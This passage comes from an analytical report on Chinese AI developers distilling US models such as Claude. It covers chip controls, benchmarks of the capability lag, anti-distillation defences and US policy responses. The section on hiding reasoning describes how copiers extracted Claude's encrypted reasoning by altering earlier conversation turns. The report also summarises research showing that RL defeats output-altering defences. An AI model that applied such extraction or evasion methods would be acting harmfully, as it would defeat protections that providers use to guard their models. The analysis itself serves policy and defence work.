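### Whether distillation strengthens the case for chip controls

Anthropic argues for chip controls on the grounds that distillation at scale takes advanced chips. This argument is weak when applied to collecting outputs, because that mostly uses the American company's chips. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those outputs doesn't take many chips either.

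The argument is much stronger for RL. A company that gets thousands of good practice tasks from Claude still needs a lot of compute to train on them, which distillation can't provide. Lambert similarly thinks that fully restricting distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have a far larger effect.

Copying also lets a developer do more with the chips it has. In the earlier command-shell example, imitation raised the share of tasks with at least one success in eight attempts from 24% to 89%, so the developer can use nearly four times as many tasks for RL with the same number of attempts. A fixed limit on chips therefore holds back a copier less than a company that starts from nothing. But the copier also gains more from each extra chip, so it loses more when it can't get one. Chip controls therefore remain useful, as Anthropic argues, although copying weakens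 them, as Just Security argues.

Efficient engineering weakens the controls too, with or without copying. V4.1-Flash uses about 16 billion parameters per token when it writes. Training a model that size on 45 trillion tokens would take roughly

$$6 \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or 2,000 H100s for twelve weeks at 30% of their top speed. That leaves out the experiments, the RL and the 40 teachers. Even so, a company with limited chips can afford the pretraining for a model that scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above Claude Opus 5. (On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 led by 51.8% to 31.2%.) Moonshot, meanwhile, says it kept RL experiments with a million-token context to a few hundred chips.

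Public evidence about which chips the developers used is incomplete. Moonshot says it trained K2 on Nvidia H800s, a version made for China that US rules allowed until October 2023. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Renting chips abroad isn't the same as smuggling them, and the rules for it were much looser at the time.

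US officials have made more serious claims about banned chips. In February 2026, one anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow it to buy. The official didn't say how the US government got this information.

The White House's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand should be possible to check. Pretraining K3 would take about 10,000 H100s for ten weeks on the earlier assumptions, and a data centre with that many would draw roughly 14 megawatts. The power company, the landlord and the server suppliers would have records of a site that size. If Moonshot used a much smaller site, it probably did only part of the training there. If the claim is true, companies can get around the chip export controls.

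### What a teacher can and cannot provide

The table assumes that the teacher is a closed US model and the developer can reach it only through an API.

| What a strong agent needs | What a teacher can do | What remains for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | **Supply them** | Filtering them and fitting them to its own model |
| Practice problems, tests and solutions | **Supply them** | Choosing the ones its model can learn from |
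| Working RL environments | **Cheapen them** | Checking for errors and ways to cheat |
| Grades for open-ended work | **Cheapen them** | Enough volume for a live run, or a grader of its own |
| Software for running millions of attempts | **Cheapen it**, by helping to write code | Design, testing and the machines themselves |
| A capable pretrained model | **Cannot supply it** | Trillions of tokens and most of the computing |
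| The student's own attempts | **Cannot supply them** | Nearly all of the generation in RL |
| Chips | **Cannot supply them**, though bought outputs save a few | Buying, renting or smuggling them |

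## What the gap between US and Chinese models shows

Both sides of the argument cite the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, noted that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lag. Two weeks later, McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was still about six to eight months behind.

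K3 was probably about five months behind US models overall. But estimates for Chinese models range from about one to ten months, depending on the tests, and none shows why the lag is that long.

### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest measure. Epoch AI takes models' scores on many benchmarks and fits one statistical model to all of them. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

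$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that this accounts for how hard each test is, and that a model doesn't need to have taken every test.

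SCSP gives K3 a score of 158 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 163. The best US models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap in time is

$$\frac{163-158}{14}\times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

This estimate is slightly too short because it assumes the two models came out on the same day. Epoch AI dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, 37 days before K3's. (If that date is right, Moonshot had longer to use Fable 5 than the 15 days its employee Randy Xian described.) On Epoch AI's trend line, the US frontier passed K3's more exact score of 157.3 around 10 February, which puts K3 just over five months behind. Comparing K3 with actual releases gives a similar gap. Its score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before K3.

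Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months on the same trend line. Converting points to months adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months.

These figures measure how long ago US models were as good as Chinese models are now. Chinese models may take longer than that to match today's best US models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview under a restricted programme in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach its level in March 2027, 11 months later.

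### Why other measures give more or less

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index in which agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score. On that index, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind US models, but considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 93 days behind. The scores come from the Progress Index, which launched in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

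*How far behind are open models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. The lag changed little when the study counted only Chinese open models. The study used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. On most benchmarks, it set a threshold at every 5% of the score and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

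METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by task length instead of scores. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, lists no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong study gives that model's horizon as 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old when K2 Thinking came out. GPT-5, three months older than K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR had earlier found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to leading models from late 2024.

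| Measure | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, from scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index, from Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| ECI, from the trend line | Kimi K3 | About 5 months |
| ECI average since 2023, from Epoch AI | Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Public benchmarks, LessWrong study | Best open models, spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, LessWrong study | Best open models, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
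| METR time horizon | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 8 months |

The measures differ on whether the lag has grown or shrunk. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Intelligence Index and found that open models' lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. The LessWrong study found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. SCSP's reading of the ECI supports this, with the US lead falling to about 3 points in January 2025 and rising to about 9 by that November.

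Lags based on release dates may also understate the gap, because US companies hold some models back. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its restricted launch. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* adds that all of K3's benchmark results came from running it at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. Its author put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

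### Which skills lag most

K3 was ahead of every US model at one kind of coding but far behind in hard mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that human judges gave K3 a rating of 1,679 for building web pages, against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual rating scale, K3 would win about 57% of direct comparisons between the two. But on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some US models scored close to 90%. According to scaling01, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in mathematics.

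There is no good separate figure for the gap in factual knowledge. The LessWrong study found a larger lag on reasoning benchmarks than on other types, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, which could explain the difference.

The lag also varies across agentic tasks, and it seems larger on longer ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran short and long cybersecurity tests on the same models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and in one long simulated attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that hadn't been among the leaders.

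A model trained mainly on another agent's records would show this pattern, since small mistakes build up over a long task, but so would a model whose developer had done less RL on long tasks. AISI also treats the long tests as weaker evidence, because it had fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability. K3 beat Fable 5 on the very long SWE-Marathon tasks, which is evidence against this pattern, although fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's score.

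AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

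In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20. McGuire reads the assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI give no figure in months in their text, and they warn that K3's place on their trend chart depends on a single benchmark.

The weakness soon shrank, at least on one hacking test. The Next Web reported in October that K3.1 Pro scored 81%, up from K3's 33%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

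### New and private tests

The LessWrong study found that the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. It suggests that developers of open models may leave some public test questions in their training data or train their models toward the tests. It predicts an even longer lag on real work, because big closed-model developers have more customers to learn from.

But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower scores. The study also notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, which could have made the US lead look bigger.

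When K3.1 Pro launched in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By early December, EconoTimes reported that it had about 46 or 47 points and trailed the leaders by 11 or 12. New US models could have widened the gap but not lowered K3.1 Pro's own score, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed its tests or settings.

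Not every Chinese model falls behind on new tests. Surge AI, which sells training data, made *DAYJOB*, a test in which agents do tax work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, almost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's 22%, but K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber skills and mathematics.

A poor result on a new test doesn't show what caused it. A model that had learned Claude's habits on familiar tasks might do badly on unfamiliar ones, but so might a model whose developer had focused its own RL training on popular benchmarks.

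### Whether the lag changed when access did

If copying US models is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, their lag should grow when they lose access to those models. The table compares the best Chinese model at each date with Epoch AI's trend line for US models.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 |
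| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 |

Each figure could easily be off by two months, but the overall rise and fall in the lag is probably real. With Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic began returning summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and in September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude. The lag grew over the following months, as we would expect if Chinese developers had been relying on copying US models.

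Other dates fit that view less well. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models when it released them in September 2024, yet DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months later with the shortest lag in the table. The lag also fell after April 2026, while both of Anthropic's restrictions were in force. Chinese developers finding better ways around the restrictions could explain that, since Anthropic counted nearly 190 million exchanges between May and July. But Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May, too early to have trained it on most of those exchanges, and K3's shorter lag may be partly due to its size, since it was far larger than any earlier open model.

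The crackdown in the summer and autumn of 2026 looks like a better test. In late July, OpenAI shut down the extraction campaign it linked to Moonshot, and in September Anthropic and the US agencies published their accusations. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes more than two quiet months for Chinese developers after K3. Some people took the silence as a sign that Chinese models couldn't advance without distillation.

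佘 writes that Chinese companies released only small, fast models in this period, but Epoch AI's data include Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro in August, neither of which matched K3. Even so, the 14 weeks between K3 and K3.1 Pro weren't unusually long. After DeepSeek-R1, more than four months passed before a Chinese model beat its ECI score.

佘 calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after US companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 67.2%.

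K3.1 Pro is good evidence against complete dependence, but it doesn't show that Moonshot had stopped using US outputs. It has the same number of parameters as K3, so Moonshot may have made it by training K3 further, partly on exchanges collected before the crackdown. Moonshot had also reportedly begun to distil Google and Meta models. A cleaner test would need a Chinese model whose developer collected all of its later training data after losing access.

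### Forecasts of a wider gap

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, chip systems that are still maturing, and the distillation crackdown. EconoTimes reported the next day that US limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, until 2027. It added that Moonshot's release gap could grow from six months to a year or more.

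A wider gap wouldn't prove that distillation had been important, because Chinese developers would have lost chips and the outputs of US models at about the same time. The shortage of chips alone could delay a model by months.

### Why the gap cannot show its own cause

A narrowing gap could have causes other than distillation. Chinese developers can also raise their models' scores by reading published research, hiring good engineers, getting more chips or training toward benchmarks.

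scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Intelligence Index, leading Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. But on the ECI, the Chinese lag was growing during those months. scaling01 lists other possible explanations as well, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the index's tests are visible targets for RL.

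Differences in the gap across skills are more useful than its overall size for judging whether distillation explains Chinese models' abilities. A developer that distills US models should come closest to them on skills where their outputs are easy to collect and useful for training, and be further behind where US companies block or hide those outputs. K3 partly fits this pattern, because it did best at coding and poorly at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the US models' safeguards for their tests, but customers' versions keep them on, which would make good hacking trajectories hard to collect for distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation.

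The gap in mathematics is harder to explain this way, because US models answer mathematics questions freely and K3 still lagged badly. A student model may need the hidden reasoning to learn mathematics, or Moonshot may have done less RL on hard problems. K3.1 Pro's jump on the hacking test is even harder to explain by copying, since the safeguards should have made hacking outputs scarce.

Chinese developers have led in some fields, as K3 did in web design, and have kept improving after losing access to US models. We would expect both if they were keeping up mainly through their own research. But a developer that distils a US model can also overtake it through its own RL, and can keep using data it collected before losing access. The current evidence therefore favours a mixture of distillation and independent research, but doesn't show the proportions.

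Some American open-weight models also lag behind. Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small the day before K3 came out, and its ECI score put it 11 months behind the US trend line. According to Raschka, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the Progress Index, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Both companies can buy chips that Moonshot can't, so access to chips isn't enough to keep up. Moonshot may have better engineers, a larger model or more of Claude's outputs, but we can't tell from the scores which matters most.

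### A comparison that could separate the causes

A better test would compare two skills, one that US companies keep selling through their APIs and one that they begin to withhold. An independent laboratory would measure the Chinese lag $L$ on each, before and after the change, using private tests. The quantity to calculate is

$$\Delta = (L^{\text{withheld}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{withheld}}_{\text{before}}) - (L^{\text{sold}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{sold}}_{\text{before}})$$

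Suppose both lags start at five months, and a year later the lag is nine months on the withheld skill and six on the other. Then $\Delta$ is three months. A shortage of chips or engineers should slow progress on both skills, so most of its effect cancels out. Private tests greatly reduce the effect of training toward benchmarks. The three months would therefore be a reasonable estimate of how much the US outputs had helped, as long as Chinese developers hadn't shifted their own research from one skill to the other.

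Cybersecurity comes closest to this experiment. AISI estimated that open models were six to ten months behind in cyber skills through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. However, GLM-5.2 had only matched US models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. If Chinese models match those two just as quickly on AISI's private tests, their developers probably didn't need to distill them, at least for Mythos Preview, which few people outside Anthropic could use.

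## Whether US developers and the government can stop the copying

If US companies could cut off access completely, copying would help Chinese developers only temporarily. They could keep training on what they had already collected, but that material would go out of date as better US models appeared. If US companies can't cut off access, Chinese developers can get new examples and practice tasks from every new US model sold to the public.

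US developers and the government can probably limit the copying but not stop it completely. US companies have made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to get since the summer of 2026, but an agent has to show customers its commands to be useful.

### Checking who the customer is

Wildeford and Bearman want American AI companies to verify customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering, especially when a customer buys a lot of access. These checks would make it harder for resellers to open thousands of accounts. Honest customers would also have to hand over documents and perhaps wait for approval, which would bother a student with a weekend project more than it would a large company.

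*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that resellers get past existing checks with false or borrowed identities. Stricter checks would still raise their costs. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from roughly 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, or about 1,150 per account. If verification added \$50 to the cost of each account, it would add about 4 cents to each exchange. An exchange with 25,000 input tokens cost 12.5 cents at February's list price for Claude Opus, but Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than official prices. A 70% discount would bring that exchange down to 3.75 cents, so an extra 4 cents could double a reseller's price. But the whole campaign would cost only \$1.25 million more, a negligible amount for Alibaba.

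### Detecting coordinated traffic

Copying is easier to recognise from a pattern across thousands of accounts than from a single request, because a request for help with a bug looks the same whether it comes from a student or from Alibaba. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

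In October, Anthropic described its own system for stopping distillation. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. It also uses a two-stage classifier to recognise and block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

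That is a low rate, but agents make a lot of requests. If it were exactly 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, the chance that an honest agent would be blocked at least once in 100 requests would be

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

The true figure is probably much lower, since errors tend to cluster in unusual kinds of work. But customers who do that work also pay for the mistakes, because Anthropic resumed charging for some blocked requests on 24 September.

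Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. At February's Opus prices, each trillion tokens would bring in \$5 million to \$25 million. Anthropic can afford that, but a smaller provider might prefer to keep the customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Copiers found that they could get Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation before sending the reasoning back to the API. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error unless the reasoning comes back with the same messages, tools and instructions that produced it. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

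On some models, the reasoning also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so a copier can't simply move its transcripts to a new account after a ban.

The protection also creates work for ordinary developers, who may have to rewrite agent programs that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through, as many do. They can instead let the API discard the reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model may then use significantly more tokens.

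In an experiment by Anthropic, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning clearly made the copying less effective, but 71.8% is still higher than any student scored on that test in the experiments described earlier. Without the student's score before training, it's hard to tell how much of its performance came from Claude.

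The advantage of full reasoning may also disappear with more training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used a weak model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from the summaries that Claude, GPT and Gemini models return. They trained a small student on the result and then ran reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems. The student was then about as good as one trained on the full reasoning of the Claude and GPT models. If this holds for large agents, a copier without the full reasoning would need some extra computing but would end up with an agent almost as skilled. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, though, and nobody has published the same test on long agent tasks.

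### Altering replies to suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for models that show their reasoning.

The teacher's developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model with parameters $\theta_P$ as a stand-in. It calculates $g$, the direction in which changing those parameters makes the small model worse at a task such as mathematics. For each possible next token, it then measures how a tiny step $\epsilon$ in that direction changes the token's probability:

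$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far. If a token becomes more probable as the small model gets worse, a student that learns to write that token will probably get worse too. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$, then picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\hat\Delta\right)$$

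where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour harmful tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 50% probability, "then" 40% and everything else 10%, at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0.5 for "then" and zero for the rest, "then" rises to 52% and "so" falls to 40%. One such change does no harm, but a long text full of them can be bad training material.

In the experiments, the teacher could still answer 70% of mathematics problems correctly while writing reasoning that made the student perform worse than it would have with no training. Making the teacher's writing more random had that effect only once the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%. But Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said in a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* that the loss of accuracy was still fairly large and that a developer wouldn't want to accept it.

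*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) later reported that the altered reasoning often contains nonsense words and endless repetition. A copier can filter these out, and the US agencies say Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Allouah and colleagues let the student model give more weight to the most useful examples, which raised its accuracy by roughly 50% compared with weighting all examples equally.

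RL weakened the method further. Javaheri and colleagues found that after RL, students trained on mildly altered reasoning nearly caught up with students trained on normal reasoning. The altered reasoning still helped, because students trained on it also did better than a student trained with RL alone. Only the heaviest alteration did lasting damage to students' performance, and it reduced the teacher's own performance by 86%.

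Other researchers have tried to reduce the drawbacks of these alterations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a version that keeps the text coherent, and *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) settles the teacher's answer before changing the reasoning, to keep the answer accurate. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning so that people can still learn from it but students learn less. Allouah and colleagues' method takes about 1.6 times the teacher's usual computing time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. These are improvements, but Javaheri and colleagues say that none of the earlier studies they know of tested a defence after further RL.

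The approach is also awkward for agents because US companies already hide most of their models' reasoning, so they would have to alter the code and commands that customers use. An honest customer wrongly flagged as a copier could get faulty code without knowing why. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says its measures against distillation on Fable 5 are visible to users. The passage also describes a separate, invisible safeguard that makes the model less useful for developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. So a company can secretly weaken its model's replies, but there is no public evidence that this has hurt a copier.

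### Keeping the strongest models back

Copiers need access to a model to collect its replies, so restricting access can stop them. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, and in June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that customers would regain access. (This probably explains why Epoch AI dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, while Moonshot's Randy Xian dates it to 1 July.) Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

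A company can instead withhold a single skill. Fable 5's safeguards stop it from answering cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues write that these safeguards reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Security researchers lose a useful tool, but most customers don't notice. US companies can hardly do the same with coding, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

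### What the government had done by December

The White House first responded with information and diplomacy, then threatened penalties. Uren (2026) writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the April measures were reasonable but wouldn't stop the copying. Much of what followed was still a proposal in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

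| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about campaigns | Promised in April; joint advisory published in September |
| Diplomatic pressure | In April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing |
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Threatened in July; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | First used in February 2026, in another matter; only proposed for distillation |
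| Bans on Chinese models in government | Bills before Congress in mid-October |
| Sanctions and lawsuits against resellers | Proposed |

Sharing information can help US providers detect copying. The agencies say copiers spread their requests over several US providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Each company may see only a little suspicious traffic, and the pattern may become obvious only when the companies compare records.

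The Entity List is much less targeted. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and Wildeford and Bearman expect the government to refuse most applications. Uren cites a Reuters report that the government was preparing in June to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that listings and sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

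Adding a company to the Entity List wouldn't necessarily stop the copying. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, yet the US agencies say Z.ai was distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Z.ai can still send requests through a reseller. Listing does more to limit a company's supply of chips and make foreign partners nervous.

Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act could hurt more. They can block financial transactions and travel, and can cover anyone who significantly supported the theft, which might include resellers. Wildeford and Bearman think they would especially hurt companies with a lot of business outside China, such as Alibaba. But the US government would first have to show that distillation is trade-secret theft, and it would risk retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures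 in July, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

The bills in Congress would reduce the reward for copying but wouldn't block access to US models. The House's China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from a list of Chinese companies and any models distilled from those models. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that US developers' own defences could make government action less urgent.

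### Is it illegal?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of use prohibit training a competing model on Claude's or GPT's replies. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, and a developer that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have accepted them. A US company would also struggle to enforce an American judgment against a business whose assets are all in China.

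Copyright offers US developers little protection against distillation. US law protects work by human authors, so text that Claude wrote on its own generally doesn't qualify. American AI companies also argue in court that training on other people's writing is fair use, which would make it awkward to sue another developer for training on their models' outputs.

Trade-secret law is more promising, but Fedasiuk and LawAI disagree about whether it applies to distillation. The owner must have tried to keep the information secret, and the copier must have obtained it improperly. Ordinary replies fit these requirements poorly, because any customer can buy them and US law allows people to reverse-engineer products they obtained honestly. Encrypted reasoning that somebody extracts through fake accounts fits better. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions but admit that these would rest on a "novel interpretation".

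It may be easier to punish the deception than the training, a distinction that Fedasiuk draws and LawAI partly supports.

### Whether cutting the volume is enough

Uren doubts that the United States can stop the copying, mainly because so many people pay for the resale market. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to Claude through it, and resellers can sell the records of their conversations to AI developers. As long as ordinary people want Claude, the market will keep producing training data, even if AI developers open no fake accounts themselves. (The data may be worse than it looks, because some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly use a cheaper one.) People can also publish their conversations. Fedasiuk concludes that a ban on distillation is unenforceable, because anyone who can see a model's output can turn it into training data.

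Stronger defences can succeed by making copying slower and more expensive, even if they don't stop all of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it doesn't mean that copiers collect 90% fewer commands or finished programs. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect.

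But there is evidence from the Chinese side that the defences work. In late November, an anonymous source familiar with Z.ai's plans said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). New limits on overseas computing could delay it further. The safeguards did not stop Z.ai altogether, since it meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model.

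Even a 99% cut in copying might leave enough data to be useful. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's traffic could have contained 1.5 million agent trajectories. Cutting that by 90% to 99% would leave 15,000 to 150,000, and SWE-smith greatly improved its student model with only 5,016. In the command-shell comparison, a student trained on about 30 times as many trajectories scored only three points higher. A leading developer would probably lose more than these results suggest, because it needs examples of very hard tasks, where the hidden reasoning matters most.

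Copiers can also switch to US models with weaker protection, as Moonshot reportedly did, so Anthropic is urging other developers and cloud platforms to build similar defences. Those defences can't protect US open-weight models, because anyone can run these models on their own machines and generate their reasoning there.

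## How copying changes the speed at which capabilities spread between countries

If some copying continues, Chinese developers will keep getting part of each US advance a few months after its release. How far behind they stay depends on when US companies release their models, how long copying takes, and how fast Chinese developers improve through their own research. Nobody has measured how fast they improve on their own, and this matters most if the United States withholds its best models or slows down.

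### A simple model of the lag

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a US leader gains $g$ points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and releases each AI model $r$ months after finishing it. A Chinese follower copies the best US model it can reach, and its own research adds $h$ points a year on top. If the model it copied came out $T$ months ago, the follower trails the leader's best private model by

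$$G = \frac{g\,r + (g-h)\,T}{12}$$

points. The term $g\,r$ is the progress the leader made before the release, and $(g-h)\,T$ is the ground the follower has lost since then.

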